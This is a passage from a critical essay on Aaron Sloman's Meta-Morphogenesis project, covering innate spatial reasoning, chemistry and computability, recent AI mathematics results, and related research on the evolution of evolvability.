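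Sloman's favourite evidence comes from deaf children in Nicaragua. New schools brought them together around 1980 and taught them lip-reading and Spanish, but the children created their own sign language. Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek reported in 2004 that younger children then made the language more systematic. To describe something rolling downhill, hearing people usually made a single gesture for both the rolling and the descent. Signers who joined the community later more often used two signs, one after the other.

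These results are good evidence that children can create linguistic structure as well as copy it, but not that late-acting genes supply the patterns. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith found in 2008 that an invented language can become more systematic when each adult learns it from the previous learner's answers, which suggests that repeated learning can also create structure. But their participants already spoke a language, so the experiment doesn't settle where the patterns come from either.

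The extension to mathematics is more speculative. Sloman cites Jean Piaget's finding that children are five or six before they understand that one-to-one matching is transitive (if the cups match the saucers and the saucers match the spoons, the cups must match the spoons). The delay could be a sign of a late-developing mechanism, but it could also reflect older children's greater experience. To confirm the theory, biologists would have to find the genes and show how their products combine with memories. Sloman calls the ideas "still far too schematic" and asks for research on the biochemistry.

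### The membrane machine

Sloman's 2018 article suggests what kind of mechanism for spatial reasoning such a genome might build. It compares the mechanism with a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. It reads a square, looks up a rule in a finite table, then writes a symbol, moves along the tape or changes state. The symbols have no parts, so one symbol can't be inside another or stretch into it.

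Sloman would replace the tape with something like a membrane. The machine could draw on the membrane, stretch, turn or slide it, and compare the result with the earlier position. For the triangle problem, it would pull *A* away from *BC* and detect that the two sides meeting at *A* were closer to parallel.

This procedure demonstrates only one case, and Sloman says it is unclear what would let the machine recognise that the change is necessary. The machine was mainly supposed to explain that recognition. It would need a way to notice that the lengths of the sides make no difference, which is clear in the Euclidean proof because the proof never mentions them.

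Sloman calls the design a "super-Turing membrane machine". Computer scientists normally use "super-Turing" for a machine that can compute something no Turing machine can, but he does not identify any such computation that the membrane could perform. He even leaves open whether a digital computer could run it as a virtual machine.

### Chemistry inside the egg

*Unsolved problems linking physics, biology, consciousness, philosophy of mathematics* (Sloman, 2021) is a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, announcing a talk for the University of Tübingen on 2 June. Sloman argued that newly hatched animals have spatial abilities before they can have trained their neural networks in the outside world, so chemical mechanisms inside the egg must provide these abilities. He suggested that similar mechanisms might underlie ancient geometry. *Recently hatched ideas about hatching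 and intelligence*, an undated recorded talk for the Singapore research agency A*STAR, takes up the same theme and treats the philosophy of mathematics as part of the philosophy of biology.

Experiments support his starting point. According to BBC Science Focus, chicks that had never interacted with a moving object ran from a shape looming overhead and slowed down when a small one swept past in the distance. Queen Mary University of London's *Chicks prove vision and touch linked at birth* reports that newly hatched chicks can also recognise by sight an object they have only touched.

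But Martin Dowd (2021) replied on the mailing list the next day with what he considered the obvious hypothesis, that the genome encodes neural wiring that already contains these abilities. A chick's brain is active well before hatching, and chemical signals guide growing nerve fibres to their targets. Chemistry could therefore build the circuits that then control the chick. Sloman needs the stronger claim that chemical processes do some of the spatial reasoning themselves, which the experiments don't test. A chick also doesn't need to understand impossibility to run from a looming shape.

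Sloman suggests that virtual machines control the chemistry of a developing embryo, with earlier machines assembling later, more sophisticated ones. He does not say how they would represent space.

### Could chemistry do what no digital computer can?

In 2012 Sloman began to wonder whether digital computers were unsuited to modelling geometric discovery. Chemistry combines continuous change, such as when molecules move or twist, with discrete change, such as when bonds form or break. He conjectures that brains use this combination to reason about continuous shapes.

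This would enable brains to do what no digital computer can only if chemical processes carried out part of the reasoning, rather than just keeping nerve cells working. The results of those processes would also have to be uncomputable, which is a much stronger condition than being slow to compute. Brains would have to obtain these results reliably despite the random thermal motion of their molecules, and geometrical reasoning would have to depend on those results.

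Much of geometry requires nothing beyond a Turing machine. In 1948 Alfred Tarski published a procedure such a machine can use to decide whether any statement of elementary Euclidean geometry is true, including Sloman's statement about the triangle, though it may take an impractically long time.

Sloman's 2020 article gives a harder example, about closed curves on a torus, the surface of a ring. He says that showing one curve can't be deformed into another requires somehow considering infinitely many deformations, and he asks how a brain or a computer could do this. Mathematicians avoid the infinite search by counting. They give each curve a direction and record how many times it goes around the ring and how many times through the hole. Both counts are whole numbers, so they can't jump during a continuous deformation, and a curve with counts (1, 0) can never become one with counts (0, 1).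 A computer can easily compare the counts. Sloman can still ask how somebody first thought of counting, but that question about discovery doesn't show that anything here is uncomputable.

Digital computers can also simulate continuous processes. To simulate reaction and diffusion, a programmer divides the tissue into small regions and time into short steps, then shrinks both until the error is acceptable. Turing used the Manchester University computer for some of the calculations in his 1952 paper. In some systems tiny errors grow quickly, so a simulation will eventually differ from the particular brain it copies. But random molecular motion disturbs the brain too, so a mechanism that works reliably in it can't depend on infinite precision.

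The simulation reply does not prove that all physics is computable. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave equation can have an uncomputable solution even when its starting conditions are computable. But their starting conditions were unusually rough, and nobody has found a chemical process in the brain that exploits anything similar. It is much more plausible that chemistry does some things faster or with less energy than a digital computer, but this would not let it compute anything that a digital computer can't.

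Turing's authority doesn't settle the matter either. Copeland argues in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that Turing never claimed that Turing machines can compute everything that any machine can. This is compatible with Sloman's conjecture but doesn't support it. Sloman also cites Turing's distinction between mathematical ingenuity, which machines can have, and intuition, which they can't. He dates it to 1936, but Turing drew it in a 1939 paper on the limits of formal logic. Turing was discussing the incompleteness that Kurt Gödel had discovered, not diagrams or chemistry.

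In the 2018 article, Sloman calls his view a "tentative conjecture", and in 2020 he writes that he knows of nobody with a theory of how brains could use chemistry to prove Euclid's theorems. He is also unconvinced by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's proposal that quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, are responsible.

### AI mathematics since 2018

In 2018 Sloman also wrote that he knew of no AI system that could make, or even understand, discoveries about what is spatially necessary or impossible. He knew that computers had been proving geometry theorems for decades, but they usually started from logical axioms and coordinates that ancient geometers didn't have.

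AI has since made many discoveries in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Its neural network suggests points to add to a figure, and a separate program deduces what follows. The network learned from about 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs, without human examples.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported further results, including some in high-dimensional geometry. On 6 October the company released 372 more results. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to approximate the best solution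 even slightly better than standard methods do, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. The proof has a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

These results refute the claim that systems trained on statistics cannot discover necessary truths. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results and describes most of the results as general proofs. A valid proof has no exceptions, even if the network that found it learned by predicting text.

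These results leave open whether AI discovers geometry as ancient people did. The language models learned from centuries of written mathematics, and Lean uses the kind of formal logic that the Greeks lacked. AlphaGeometry used no human proofs, but its designers gave it a language of points and lines and the rules of deduction. The proofs can also be hard for people to follow. Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that people had apparently understood almost none of them. Sloman's respondents were in nearly the opposite position, since they saw the answer about the triangle but often couldn't explain it.

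Sloman came closest to a reply in his 2021 message, where he wrote that neither logic-based theorem provers nor neural networks that collect statistics could "model or explain" the ancient discoveries. He considered the two separately, but AI systems for mathematics now often combine them, with a network finding a proof and a logical system checking it. The combination works very well, but its ability to prove theorems doesn't explain how a Greek geometer's brain made those discoveries. A better test would be to give an AI system experience of moving and handling objects, but no written geometry or built-in axioms, and see whether it came to recognise that some arrangements are impossible and could explain why.

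## What the project has produced and who has taken it up

The Meta-Morphogenesis project has not produced an AI system that could take such a test. Sloman's project page lists five long-term aims: building working models, extending the list of transitions in information processing, filling in the details, testing the ideas through empirical research, and resolving connected philosophical problems. He has made much more progress on the list and the philosophy than on the tests and models.

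### The five aims

The project's first product was a list of transitions in information processing. On the page for his 2012 Oxford talk, Sloman wrote that we need much better descriptions of what needs explaining before anyone can explain how minds came out of a cloud of dust. The list on that page ends "More examples to be collected here", and he later kept a longer draft on a separate web page. It is a collection of examples, and for most of them he doesn't say which organisms first made the transition, roughly when, or what evidence would show it.

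Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed just eight transitions and described the state of life before and after each one, which made their list easy to argue with. In 2015 Szathmáry published a revised version that no longer counted sex as a separate transition. Sloman's list is harder to correct because it is open-ended, and almost any example can be added to it.

The most detailed parts of the project are the 2017 chapter on construction kits and the theory of the meta-configured genome, but the genome theory is older than the project. Chappell and Sloman had already described a large part of the programme in their 2007 abstract. They wrote that scientists and engineers had yet to rediscover the full variety of mechanisms that evolution had found. They hoped that studying this variety would show how evolution happens, help to explain human and animal intelligence and suggest new designs for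 machines. In 2011 Sloman added Turing's chemistry and a new emphasis on how the products of evolution change evolution itself.

Much less work addresses the empirical aim. Chappell, Demery and colleagues (2012) come closest in *How to build an information gathering and processing system*, with Sloman as one of the four authors. They ask what an animal or robot needs to collect information and use it in new situations, and they discuss the trade-offs between designs. The paper is useful for planning experiments, but it doesn't test the project's ideas.

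The genome theory, at least, can be tested. In 2005 Ben Kenward and colleagues reported that hand-raised New Caledonian crows began using twigs to get food out of crevices, even when nobody had shown them how. This suggests that the birds inherit much of the ability, but it isn't evidence that memories of earlier play fill gaps in an inherited pattern, as Chappell and Sloman's theory requires. A biologist could test that by giving groups of young crows different objects to play with and seeing whether the groups later used tools in correspondingly different ways. If early play made no difference, the theory would be hard to defend for this ability.

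The Meta-Morphogenesis project has produced no working model comparable to Sloman's earlier work in robotics. The membrane machine, for instance, exists only as a description. Sloman knew how to build working models. A 2007 paper that he wrote with eight colleagues, listed in the online index ML Anthology, is about a robot that combined vision, language, planning and the handling of objects.

Sloman has done most on the philosophical problems, which don't require a laboratory. His arguments about virtual machines and about Kant are developed well enough for other philosophers to attack, but he hasn't settled either question. In the 2020 article he describes his foundations for the study of consciousness as "still tentative and incomplete". The American Philosophical Association gave him its K. Jon Barwise Prize that year for his contributions to philosophy and computing. The prize recognised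 a career going back to the 1960s, so it is weak evidence about the project in particular.

### One researcher and his website

Sloman had been retired for about ten years when the project began, and he said he would not seek funding for it. He was therefore free to work on a question that might take generations, without having to promise results within three years, but he lacked the research assistants and laboratory that the tests and models would have needed. He did most of the work on this project alone, whereas nine people wrote the 2007 robot paper.

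Most of the project consists of interlinked web pages that Sloman kept revising. He often asked readers to save a link instead of a copy, since a copy would go out of date. He was also still updating the free online edition of his 1978 book in 2019. It includes a warning not to cite the PDF's page numbers because they may change.

Sloman's constant revision of the project's website is good for the ideas but makes them harder for others to discuss. If a critic quotes a sentence and Sloman later rewrites it, readers can't easily tell whether the critic misunderstood him or he changed his mind. It is also hard to establish when he first had an idea. Some of the fixed publications depend on the website too. His 2017 paper for a conference on cognitive modelling appeared without its references, for lack of space, with a footnote linking to a fuller copy on his Birmingham pages.

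The safest sources to cite for the main claims are the 2013 and 2017 chapters and the 2018 and 2020 articles, because they can't change. Citations of drafts should give the date they were read and, if possible, link to a dated copy in the Internet Archive. A researcher continuing the project would find hundreds of questions in the drafts, but little data or software to build on.

Sloman's choice of venues probably also limited his audience. ML Anthology lists eight of his conference papers, the latest from 2007, and none from the project. The index covers only some venues and omits the 2017 paper, for example, but someone who followed AI mainly through the big conferences it covers could easily have missed meta-morphogenesis.

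### Activity since 2020

Sloman kept working on the project after the 2020 article. At 84 he was preparing his Tübingen talk on chemistry inside the egg. The A*STAR talk is undated, and dated evidence of new work after June 2021 is hard to find.

The project's home was the University of Birmingham's computer science website. An archive run by GetPoplog, a site devoted to the Poplog programming system, now also has a copy of the project page. Sloman managed Poplog's development in the 1980s. Another site, the CogAff archive, was online in October 2025. It is named after his earlier Cognition and Affect project and holds his CV, among other material.

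These archives make the drafts more likely to survive, but their being online doesn't mean that anyone is still adding to the research. There is no good evidence that the project was still active in 2025 or 2026.

### Who has used the idea

The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic has cited meta-morphogenesis in her work on natural computation, which treats processes throughout nature as forms of computing, but she does not develop the idea. In *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI*, she mentions Sloman's work in one sentence before turning to another theory.

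Her own programme overlaps with his. In *Computing Nature* (2012), she and Raffaela Giovagnoli proposed reconstructing the evolution of life, especially of nervous systems and brains, in terms of information and computation as future work. They also wanted to simulate the development of the physical universe from minimal assumptions, as a network of agents exchanging messages, and to explain how symbols emerge from processes that don't use them. Her later review *Natural Computational Architectures for Cognitive Info-Communication* (2021) treats cognition as a continuum from single cells to humans.

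Sloman and Dodig-Crnkovic differ over how much of nature to include. Dodig-Crnkovic counts evolution itself as a long computation, and on her view rivers and snow compute too. Sloman wants to know what organisms do with information that rivers don't. Her framework leaves room for that question but doesn't answer it, because even if everything computes, a theory still needs some way to pick out the steps that made a bacterium different from a river and a geometer different from a bacterium.

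Sloman has had more influence through people than through this theory. Many speakers at a symposium in his honour, whose papers were published in 2014, said that working with him had changed their academic lives. *Alan Turing: His Work and Impact*, which includes a short chapter by Sloman, won the top prize in the Association of American Publishers' awards for scholarly books. The prize was for the whole book, a very large edition of Turing's papers with dozens of commentaries, and not for Sloman's chapter in particular.

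The small uptake is at most weak evidence that the ideas are wrong. The drafts are long and keep changing, and they don't give biologists an obvious experiment to run next. Biologists have also had their own term for part of the subject since the late 1980s, the "evolution of evolvability", meaning changes in a population's capacity to produce useful variation. They could therefore study how evolution changes its own mechanisms without needing Sloman's term.

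### Related research outside the project

After mentioning Sloman, Dodig-Crnkovic turns to a theory by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Valiant's theory has no connection with the Meta-Morphogenesis project, but unlike Sloman's theory of construction kits, it provides a way to prove that evolution cannot reach certain results.

In "Evolvability" (2009), Valiant treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning. Suppose an organism has sensors that can each be on or off, and in every situation *x* it either acts (+1) or doesn't (−1). Let *f*(*x*) be the best response, *r*(*x*) the organism's actual response and *D*(*x*) the probability of the situation. The organism's performance is

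$$P(r)=\sum_x D(x)\,f(x)\,r(x)$$

This is 1 if the organism always responds correctly and 0 if it is right half the time. Mutation produces variants of *r*, and selection favours those that perform better. Valiant counts a class of responses as evolvable if this process can get close to the best response without the population or the number of generations growing exponentially with the number of sensors.

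Some simple responses are evolvable in this sense, such as acting only when all the sensors in a certain set are on, provided that all situations are equally likely. Others are not, such as acting when an odd number of the sensors in a certain set are on. With 40 sensors there are about a trillion possible sets. An organism that applies the odd-number rule to the wrong set performs at exactly 0, even if its set differs from the right one by a single sensor, so selection has almost no differences in performance to act on.

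Valiant's result depends on his assumptions, and it might not hold for a real organism that evolves a new sensor or lives where some situations are more common than others. But a critic can see exactly which assumption to dispute. Valiant's theory is also narrower in scope than Sloman's, because Valiant takes the set of possible responses as given, whereas Sloman asks how new kinds of response become available to evolution.

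Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein come closer to that question in "Transitions in Cognitive Evolution" (2023). They argue that a transition should count as major if it changes what can evolve afterwards, which is similar to Sloman's definition of meta-morphogenesis. They propose five kinds of nervous system, beginning with decentralised nets like those of jellyfish. The next three add, in turn, central control, signals that loop back through the network, and many such loops working in parallel. The fifth kind, which they call reflective, can reorganise its own flow of information. This list is much shorter than Sloman's and easier to test, because anatomists can look for the wiring. But it leaves out everything before nerves, including the chemistry that Sloman thinks other researchers neglect.

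Programmers have also built small systems in which the mechanism of change itself changes. In genetic programming, a computer repeatedly recombines and alters programs, keeping those that do a task best. The programmer normally fixes the rules of recombination, but in 1999 Wolfgang Kantschik, Peter Dittrich and colleagues let these rules evolve too. Applying the rules to themselves worked badly, but a version with a separate level of rules for recombining the ordinary ones performed better than the others they tried. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) cites their paper. It argues that organisms modify themselves in ways that standard mathematical methods struggle to describe, and suggests genetic programming as one of several better approaches.

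"Experimental Evolution of Evolvability" (2025), by Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey, reports a direct experimental demonstration in bacteria. The experimenters made lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* switch back and forth between two states for about three years. When a lineage failed to produce the right mutant in time, they discarded it and replaced it with a copy of a successful one. Eventually one lineage evolved a stretch of DNA in which the necessary mutations occurred up to 10,000 times more often, so its descendants could switch quickly.

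Selection had changed the supply of variation, so this is a measured case of what Sloman calls meta-morphogenesis, though a very small one. The bacteria became better at repeating a change their ancestors had already made many times, while Sloman most wants to explain how evolution came to produce abilities that no ancestor had.
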